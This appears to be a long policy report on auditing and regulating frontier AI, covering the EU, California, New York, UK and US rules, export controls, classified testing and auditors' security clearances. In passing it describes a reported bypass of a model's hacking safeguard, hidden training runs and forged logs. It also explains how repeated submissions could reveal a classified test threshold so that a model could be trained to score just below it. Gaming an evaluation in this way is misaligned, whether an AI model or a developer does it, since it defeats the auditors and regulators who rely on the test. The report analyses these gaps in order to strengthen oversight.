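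The AI Office may not have enough staff for enforcement. Christoph wrote in May that the unit supervising the riskiest models was small and that the supply of qualified outside evaluators was even smaller. He cited a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Pour Demain is one of the groups behind the open letter.

### California, New York and the United Kingdom

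California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publication. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The act itself, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

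SB 53 does not require developers to admit auditors, so a developer whose published framework does not mention auditors can refuse them without breaking the act. If the framework commits the developer to giving outside auditors its training records, a refusal could breach the framework, and the penalty for a breach can be up to $1 million under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The attorney general can also subpoena records when investigating a suspected breach, but would first need a reason to suspect one.

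A law that punishes broken promises also gives developers a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a careful lawyer would advise a developer to write "we may consult external experts" in its framework rather than "auditors will see our training logs". The penalty is also small. A developer that stood to gain $1 billion from a hidden training run would risk a fine of at most $1 million per violation.

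New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after she and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office has broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The state's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties, according to Davis Polk, another law firm.

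The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports that a developer that fails to file its disclosures owes $1,000 a day. A full year without filing costs $365,000, about as much as a basic AAL-1 audit. The new office's power to make rules may matter more than the fines. A specialised regulator can demand more detailed disclosures as it learns what to ask for, whereas California's attorney general must wait for a violation and then sue. In December 2026, though, a New York official could do nothing under the act about the missing logs.

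The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. UK AISI tests models because developers let it, and a developer that refused access would break no AI law. Existing regulators have powers for their own purposes. For example, the data protection regulator can demand information about personal data used in training, but it has no mandate to search for hidden training runs.

Parliament can request information, as Liam Byrne's committee did when it asked for METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. Commons committees may formally call for papers, but in practice they have no reliable way to punish a company that refuses, since the House of Commons last imposed a fine in 1666. A refusal can embarrass a company, but Anthropic evidently accepted that rather than disclose the unredacted report.

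### The voluntary federal framework in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It concerns "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the National Security Agency sets using a classified benchmark.

Section 3(b) required officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose the partners that get early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

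Under section 3(c), that part of the order does not authorise officials to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that stops short of licensing, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

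The order does not help officials with the day-ten refusal. It provides for access to a finished or nearly finished model, not to training records, and a developer may decline even that. Developers that do take part are still bound by a long-standing federal law that makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly make a materially false statement to federal officials on a matter within their jurisdiction. A developer can therefore legally refuse a federal tester but may commit a crime by handing over forged logs. Punishing forgery but not refusal creates better incentives than fining both equally, but it also encourages a developer with something to hide to stay away.

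### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after signing the order, the administration found a way to stop a release. On 9 June, Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use for hacking. A person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

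On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice that imposes an export licence requirement on one named company. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos or Fable, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

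Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it responded to the letter about exports by disabling both models for everyone, including American customers.

The government's stated concern was military espionage. Lutnick wrote that intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials told Anthropic they believed someone had found a way around a safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from identifying software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

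The Commerce Department had acted without consulting other departments in the usual way. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters need no such review. S&P Global (2026) reports that members asked him whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny that the executive had raised concerns, but said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He indicated that assessment was the job of CAISI, as CAISSI was then called.

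The restrictions came off in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them proactively
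- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

OpenAI had meanwhile told officials about GPT-5.6 before its launch. At their request, it changed its plans and released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

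The legal basis of the letter is doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. According to an export control expert, the department had never used the 2018 law in this way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two further problems. The department had previously treated model weights as subject to its controls, but not a model as such. It had also advised, in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Customers of Fable 5 used it over the internet and never received its weights.

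A bill pending in Congress would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it cannot do so yet. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities supports the concern about military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person in every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

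### Whether this amounts to licensing

Three weeks after an executive order that disclaimed any licensing system, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were waiting for official permission. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from OpenAI's delay that the government had not merely singled out Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues at length that the administration decided which standards the models had to meet, who got early access and when the public could have them, without explicit authority from Congress. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, repeated the charge in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), when the administration had still not published its framework.

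Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When a member of Congress asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can decline to take part in the framework, but it then risks a letter like Anthropic's.

The administration can reply that it used an existing power against a specific danger, and that developers need no general permit. That is largely right as a description of the law, but in practice the developer carries much of the burden of licensing without the protections. A licensing statute normally sets out what an applicant must prove, how long the decision may take and where to appeal. Anthropic appears to have had an approval before its launch, but it protected the company for only three days.

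In its response on 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and that the Commerce Department's action did not meet that standard. Anthropic has an interest in making its products harder to block, but its position is close to that of the Center for American Progress, which thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

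The episode also shows how a government can use one power to get what it has no right to demand. Officials obtained Anthropic's cooperation on future models by stopping the current ones and then negotiating. In the day-ten example, an official could likewise hint at an export letter until the logs arrived. But an export control is a poor tool for obtaining logs. Its legal grounds concern foreign access, not missing records, and it would not stop an all-American team from continuing a training run. People outside the negotiation would also find it hard to tell whether the government had asked for the logs or for something else.

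### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to replace the government's improvised approach with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how far each power would reach.

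The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator already working in the building would probably notice missing chip-hours before day ten, and could more easily tell whether the developer had doctored its logs. However, people would speak less candidly with an official present.

The same bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Unlike the EU's fines, this penalty follows harm rather than a refusal, so a developer that kept its logs secret but caused no damage would owe nothing under the provision.

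The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, has the strongest power to stop a release, because a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. Today the government has to prove its case before it can block a model, so delay helps the developer. Under the Act, each day without the logs in the day-ten example would delay the developer's own launch, so the regulator might not need a fine. But approval for release gives no such leverage over a model that the developer means to use only internally.

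The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is closer to a power over training than anything in the EU's rules. However, the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator evaluations and the power to block models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would not know in advance what they must do to keep the government from stopping a model, which was part of Anthropic's complaint in June. Leaving out standards at least avoids locking in poor tests too early.

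None of the three is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

Any of these bills would probably face a challenge in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine the main arguments against requiring government approval before models are released, and conclude that such a system could survive if Congress creates it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. An agency that stretched an old statute to cover AI would be vulnerable, and the June letter is open to this objection. Mark and Scher worry more that the procedures agencies must follow to make rules may be too slow for AI.

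**Model weights as speech.** The First Amendment restricts the government's power to license speech in advance, but courts have not settled whether it protects model weights. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that source code was speech. Mark and Scher infer that the Constitution likely protects a model's algorithms, which people write and read, but not its weights, which are long lists of numbers that instruct a machine. The Bernstein litigation left no binding precedent, so a court could decide otherwise.

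Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whatever the courts decide. The Supreme Court described such protections for films in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and bear the burden of proof there. An AI licensing law could copy these rules with only modest drawbacks. Lutnick's letter had no comparable protections. It stayed in force until he chose to withdraw it, and anyone who objected had to sue.

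The free speech argument is weaker against a demand for training logs, because a developer that gives records to an official in confidence can still publish whatever it likes.

**Inspection without a warrant.** The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner turned them away. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the court counted only four that it had ever recognised: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation. Congress could try to extend the exception to frontier AI by statute, but could not be sure the courts would accept it.

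*Patel* resembles the day-ten example. Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. The court struck the rule down because the hotelier had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An AI regulator could therefore order a developer to produce its logs, but would have to let the developer object before punishing it. A judge could hear the objection within days if Congress provided for it.

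Unannounced visits to data centres, which AAL-4 audits need, are harder but still possible. Under *Barlow's*, inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of a specific violation if they chose the site under a neutral plan, and they can apply for it without telling the owner. A law could provide for such warrants and so keep the visits unannounced. A developer could also consent to inspections in advance, for example in return for a government contract.

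**Enforcement by private bodies.** Congress cannot simply give private auditors the government's coercive powers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Private bodies may help regulate an industry if a public agency supervises them, but courts disagree about how closely it must do so. Federal appeals courts have split over a private horse-racing authority that can search premises and impose fines.

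In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm would likely win its argument that a private organisation could not put it out of business on its own. A private "auditor of auditors" that could end a company's right to audit, or a private certifier that could block a model, would be open to the same challenge.

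This limit fits the division of work that the day-ten example suggests. The private auditor asks for the logs, records the refusal and explains to a public regulator why the logs matter. The regulator orders the developer to produce the logs, a judge hears any objection, and the regulator or the court imposes the penalty. The auditor needs no coercive powers, but it does need a legal right to report the refusal, because a confidentiality clause in its contract could otherwise stop it from reporting.

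## National security information in an audit

Some of the information an auditor needs belongs to a government. A judge can order a developer to hand over its training logs because the developer owns them, but an engineer who shows an auditor classified documents without official permission commits a crime, even if the audit contract and the company allow it.

### Classified information, Restricted Data and trade secrets

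| Kind of information | Example in an audit | Who can let an auditor see it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | A training method | The developer, by contract |
| Sensitive but unclassified information | An agency's notes on weak points in a power grid | The agency, under its handling rules; no clearance needed |
| Classified information | Hacking techniques that a foreign intelligence service uses | The government, for people with a clearance |
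| Restricted Data | How a nuclear weapon works | The US government, usually through the Energy Department's own clearances |

The United States classifies information by the harm that its disclosure could be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The British levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. A reader needs an official reason to see the particular document as well as a clearance.

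American classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If METR writes its own hacking test and a model passes it, the result is not classified, however alarming, but a government agency that runs the same test can classify the result. An agency can also classify a collection of public facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts did not, such as which models can carry out which steps of an attack.

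Restricted Data, a separate category under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and much of the information about producing their materials. It is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it. The US government holds that this applies even to what a private person works out alone, but no appeals court has settled the point. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who had seen no classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

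The transcripts of a test of an AI model's nuclear weapons knowledge might contain Restricted Data, and a private auditor without a clearance would have no safe way to find out.

Trade secrets are easier to handle than national security information because their owner can choose to share them, and if they leak, damages can cover at least part of the loss. But the two categories can overlap. Brundage and colleagues note that even a model's answers about nuclear technology can be sensitive, and that export controls may keep foreign auditors from seeing material that a contract would let them see.

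### Testing for nuclear risk

To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers have to know which of its answers are correct and which would matter to a weapons builder. In the United States, much of that knowledge sits with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, and with the national laboratories. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two sides later built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones:

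1. For a year, NNSA staff tried to draw dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment.
2. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of warning signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, so that it did not have to show the agency any users' conversations.
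5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic made changes and the two repeated the cycle.

The NNSA did not share its classified knowledge with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not share its users' data with the NNSA. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right.

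These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning. All the errors were misses, so if *p* is the share of concerning prompts, then 0.052 × *p* = 0.038. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If it used 300, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of harmless conversations could still classify all 80 correctly.

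That uncertainty matters because most real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 are concerning. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would produce 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. These results do not measure how many concerning conversations the classifier missed.

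The project built a safeguard rather than auditing one, but it shows how far an auditor could get without secret information. An uncleared auditor could rerun the prompts and confirm the 94.8 per cent figure. However, the NNSA may have left some warning signs off the list because they were too secret to share. The classifier might then miss conversations that show those signs, and the test would not reveal this because its prompts also came from material the NNSA was willing to share. Only someone who knew the omitted signs could check whether the classifier missed them.

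For other threats, the knowledge is spread across the government. In November 2024 the centre now called CAISI set up a taskforce to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's first members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

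### The classified benchmark for hacking ability

The NNSA and Anthropic published their test scores, but the test under Executive Order 14409 is itself secret. Section 3(a) of the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. They must also determine the threshold for covered frontier models. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials, including CISA's director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

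The order does not make clear whether the NSA director sets the threshold, decides whether each model has crossed it, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving the director both tasks, and objects that nobody outside has the role or the expertise to catch a mistake. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision lies with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

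The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. A developer may therefore not know how close its next model is to being covered.

The White House has chosen not to publish the voluntary framework for giving the government access to models, but the framework is not classified, so an auditor would need a copy of it but not a security clearance. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who had access to them. An auditor could use these logs to see who had handled a model without seeing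 any test questions.

Outsiders may not even learn whether a developer has taken part. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies. A hospital choosing between two models might therefore be unable to tell which of them the government had tested.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure premises and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add a knowledgeable second opinion, but the process would take more time. The centres would also be less independent of the government than of the developers,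 because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

A check from inside the government may also be weak. CISA helps set up the tests and advises the NSA director, but it has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

Testing that the order did not classify also became more secret. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, although Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the centre was expected to keep testing internally. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its earlier reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

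The centre published again on 23 July, releasing NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a Chinese model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The study did not name the American models. Two models that average 76.2 could both score about 76, or one could score 60 and the other 92, so a reader learns that American models are ahead but not which of them is the most dangerous.

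### Models on classified networks

Some developers also run models for defence and intelligence customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. Only people working in classified environments could use them. Anthropic said these models refused less often when handling classified material, so testing the public Claude models could not establish how Claude Gov behaved.

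Such use is likely to grow. The Congressional Research Service reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

Government testers can work in classified environments that private auditors cannot enter. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in such environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place in classified environments or report their results.

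An uncleared auditor can still check what goes into a classified system. Suppose the developer says 4 million of its 6 million missing chip-hours went to a classified cluster. The auditor can count the chips the developer delivered there. The auditor can also fingerprint the model's weights before they enter, to prove which model went in. However, someone inside could retrain the model the next day, and the auditor could not detect this from the earlier fingerprint.

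A cleared official could inspect the cluster and sign a statement that no large training run had taken place on it. The auditor should then report that 2 million chip-hours remain unexplained and that only the official's statement accounts for the other 4 million.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes many such systems. It exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", the act still covers a system that a company sells to both an army and a hospital. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, not the general-purpose models that the AI Office supervises. A developer therefore keeps its duties for a commercial model even if a defence ministry builds a secret system on top of it. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model built only for a defence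 ministry.

Classified customers also create a problem for the assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues mention security clearances only at AAL-4, but at AAL-3 auditors already need the authority to examine any system, process or decision. If a developer has classified customers, a team without clearances cannot examine everything. It would have to add cleared members or exclude the classified work, and an audit that excluded this work would not meet AAL-3 as the paper describes it.

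### What an uncleared auditor can conclude

Checking that a developer followed a procedure is different from checking that the procedure was any good. Suppose a developer promises to submit every new model to the government's classified hacking test, and to hold back any model above the threshold until it has added safeguards. An auditor without a clearance can check most of this:

- the model that the developer submitted is the one it later released
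- the testers received a version without safeguards, and had it for as long as the developer claims
- the government's answer arrived before the release
- if the answer was "above", the developer added the safeguards first.

The auditor needs documents, fingerprints of the weights, interviews and confirmation from the agency, but not the test questions or the threshold. Brundage and colleagues give a similar example of an AAL-2 conclusion, in which the auditor confirms that a company followed its release procedure and independently reproduces its capability tests. If the test is classified, an uncleared auditor can confirm only that the company followed the procedure.

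A developer can follow the testing procedure perfectly and still release a dangerous model. The test may leave out a technique that a foreign intelligence service began using last month, or the threshold may be too high. To judge the test or the threshold, an auditor has to know what attackers can already do and what they still find difficult, and governments keep much of that secret.

An auditor without a security clearance can be more confident that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended network in a test that METR designed, it has that ability, and no classified information could change this. If the model fails, it may still have the ability, because METR has shown only that it failed this particular test.

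A failure is more reassuring if the model falls far short, because the secret details hardly matter if it cannot manage the basic steps that every known attack requires. This argument works well for a weak model but poorly for the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent in the July study.

How much an auditor needs a clearance also depends on the threat. In biology, much of the relevant science is published in journals, so uncleared biologists can write demanding tests of whether a model gives a novice dangerous help. The secrets are more likely to concern which groups are trying to build a weapon and what has stopped them so far. An auditor needs those facts to judge whether the developer has set its threshold in the right place, but not to measure how much the model helps. For nuclear weapons, the technical facts are secret, so an uncleared auditor may not be able to grade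 the model's answers.

An uncleared auditor can therefore reach sound conclusions about procedures, dangerous abilities that the auditor has demonstrated, and models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. But the auditor can't soundly conclude alone that a highly capable model is safe against threats that only governments understand. A private lead auditor could still publish that conclusion based on a cleared colleague's statement, but should say that it relies on that statement.

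### Reporting a result without revealing the secret

The agency could tell the auditor only whether the model scored above or below the threshold. This reveals little about the test, but it also hides how close the result was. Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent and the model solves 55 of 100 tasks. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model's true success rate could easily be above the threshold. The auditor would receive the same "below" for a model that solved 5 tasks. The agency could reduce this problem by also stating how confident it is in the result.

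Reporting only "above" also gives engineers little help, because they have to fix a problem that nobody will describe to them. The NNSA dealt with this by giving Anthropic a list of warning signs it could act on.

Even a one-word answer can leak information if a developer can submit enough models. Each answer can halve the range in which the threshold may lie, so seven answers could locate it to within a point on a 100-point scale. The developer would need a series of models whose scores it could predict from its own tests. Once it knew the threshold, it could train a model to score just below it. The agency can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions.

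**Unclassified proxy tests.** A government can help write a test that contains no secrets but measures related skills. DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, might serve as one. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed it with CAISSI and released it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Scale keeps the test data private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance.

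Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. An uncleared auditor could use these results to compare models and their safeguards, but could not infer from a score of 67 per cent how much a model would help someone make a chemical weapon.

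To make that inference, the auditor would need to know how well the proxy predicts the classified result. Suppose an agency ran 20 models on both tests and announced that the tests gave the same verdict for 18. The agreement is 90 per cent, but with only 20 models the true rate could be as low as 68 per cent. The tests might also disagree on the next model, especially if its developer had trained it on similar questions. A proxy is therefore better for deciding which models need the classified test than for replacing it.

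**Redacted reports.** An auditor can write a full report for cleared readers and publish the rest. The public then sees much more of the reasoning than a one-word verdict would show, but cannot tell whether the hidden part supports the published part. In November 2026, for example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models with public findings and recommendations and a classified annex. The annex may contain the best evidence for the findings, or reasons to doubt them.

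California's SB 53 has a useful rule for documents developers must publish. Developers may redact material to protect national security, among other reasons, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as security allows. They must also keep the full text for five years, so that someone with the right to see it can check it later.

An auditor can state whether the hidden material would change the conclusion, as METR did for its spring pilot. If the material is classified, only an auditor with a clearance could make that statement, and the government that issued the clearance would probably review the wording before publication.

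## Security clearances and nationality rules: who may join an audit team

In the United States, an auditor who needs classified information must have a federal agency sponsor their security clearance and, with rare exceptions, must be an American citizen. Export law separately governs which foreigners may see a developer's own technology, and the two sets of rules define "foreign" differently. An Indian citizen with a green card (American permanent residency) is treated like an American under the ordinary export rules but cannot hold an American clearance.

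### How a private auditor gets classified access in the United States

An audit organisation and its staff have to get through six steps, some of which can run in parallel:

1. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the organisation. The sponsor has to show that the organisation needs classified information for particular government work.
2. Each person who will see the information fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use, criminal record and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and officials weigh the results against 13 published guidelines.
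3. The organisation obtains a facility clearance, which is a decision about the organisation and not just its building. It has to be formed under American law, and its most senior manager and its security officers need personal clearances at the same level.
4. Officials look for foreign ownership, control or influence. The organisation must declare, for example, any foreigner who owns 5 per cent of its voting shares and any single foreign source that provides 5 per cent of its revenue.
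5. Officials approve the rooms, safes and computers that will hold the material. An organisation without approved rooms can still get a facility clearance, but its staff may then read classified documents only at someone else's approved site.
6. Whoever holds a document decides whether the reader needs it for official work. This test, called need to know, applies to every item separately.

Finding a sponsor, the first step, is the hardest for a private auditor. The developer that hires the auditor can act as sponsor only if it has a clearance and the audit is part of its classified government work. Otherwise the auditor has to persuade an agency that the audit serves the government, and the agency can refuse without giving a reason.

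The fourth step matters because AI auditing is an international business. An auditor that earned a tenth of its income from the EU AI Office would have to declare it. This income would not disqualify the auditor, but officials could require safeguards, such as putting cleared Americans in charge of the classified work. A British audit firm would have to set up an American subsidiary and wall it off from the parent company.

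The sixth step means that a clearance never guarantees access. An auditor with a Top Secret clearance could learn the threshold for covered frontier models only if the NSA agreed that the auditor needed it. Some intelligence about foreign hackers requires a further approval beyond Top Secret, and nuclear weapons data usually requires an L or Q clearance from the Energy Department.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that carries out most clearance investigations, reported that a new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025. A 2004 law called for agencies to decide 90 per cent of applications within an average of 60 days. At the 2025 pace, an auditor who applied on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, would get an answer in February 2027, months after Anthropic launched another model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September.

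### British vetting and the routes for non-citizens

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Regular access to Secret | Secret clearance | Security Check |
| Regular access to Top Secret | Top Secret clearance | Developed Vetting |
| Citizenship | Required, with a narrow exception up to Secret | Not always required, but some posts are reserved for British citizens |
| Residence | No fixed period | Usually 5 years for a Security Check and 10 for Developed Vetting |
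| Organisations | Facility clearance | Facility Security Clearance |
| Time | About eight months on average for Top Secret in 2025 | Targets of 25 working days for most Security Checks and 95 for most Developed Vetting |

Britain also has a lighter check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, work history, the right to work and unspent convictions. It allows access to Official information and occasional access to Secret information. The British targets are faster than the American average, but the National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, found in 2023 that the vetting service had been missing its target for Developed Vetting.

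The United States can make an exception for a non-citizen by granting a limited access authorisation. The person must have a rare skill that a specific government contract urgently needs and that no suitable American can readily supply. The authorisation goes no higher than Secret and excludes nuclear weapons data and most intelligence. It also covers only information that the United States could release to the person's own country. A specialist in a model's internal workings might qualify, but these limits would rule out access to much of the information the audit needed.

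A Briton with a British clearance has a better route to American classified information. The two governments recognise each other's clearances for information they have agreed to share, so the British government can vouch for the auditor and the American government can release a document. But American officials mark some material as not for release to any foreigner, and a British clearance does not give access to it.

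The routes matter less for someone from a country that has no such agreement with the United States. That person could live in Britain for ten years, pass Developed Vetting and read British secrets, but still not be allowed to see an American document that the US government had released only to British citizens.

### Export permission is a separate matter

Clearances protect information that governments control. Model weights and training methods usually belong to the developer, so an auditor can see them without a clearance. But if the auditor is foreign, the developer may need an export licence first.

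Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A conversation or a look at a screen can be a release. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a visiting British auditor, the law treats this as sending the code to Britain, and the developer needs a licence if sending it there would require one.

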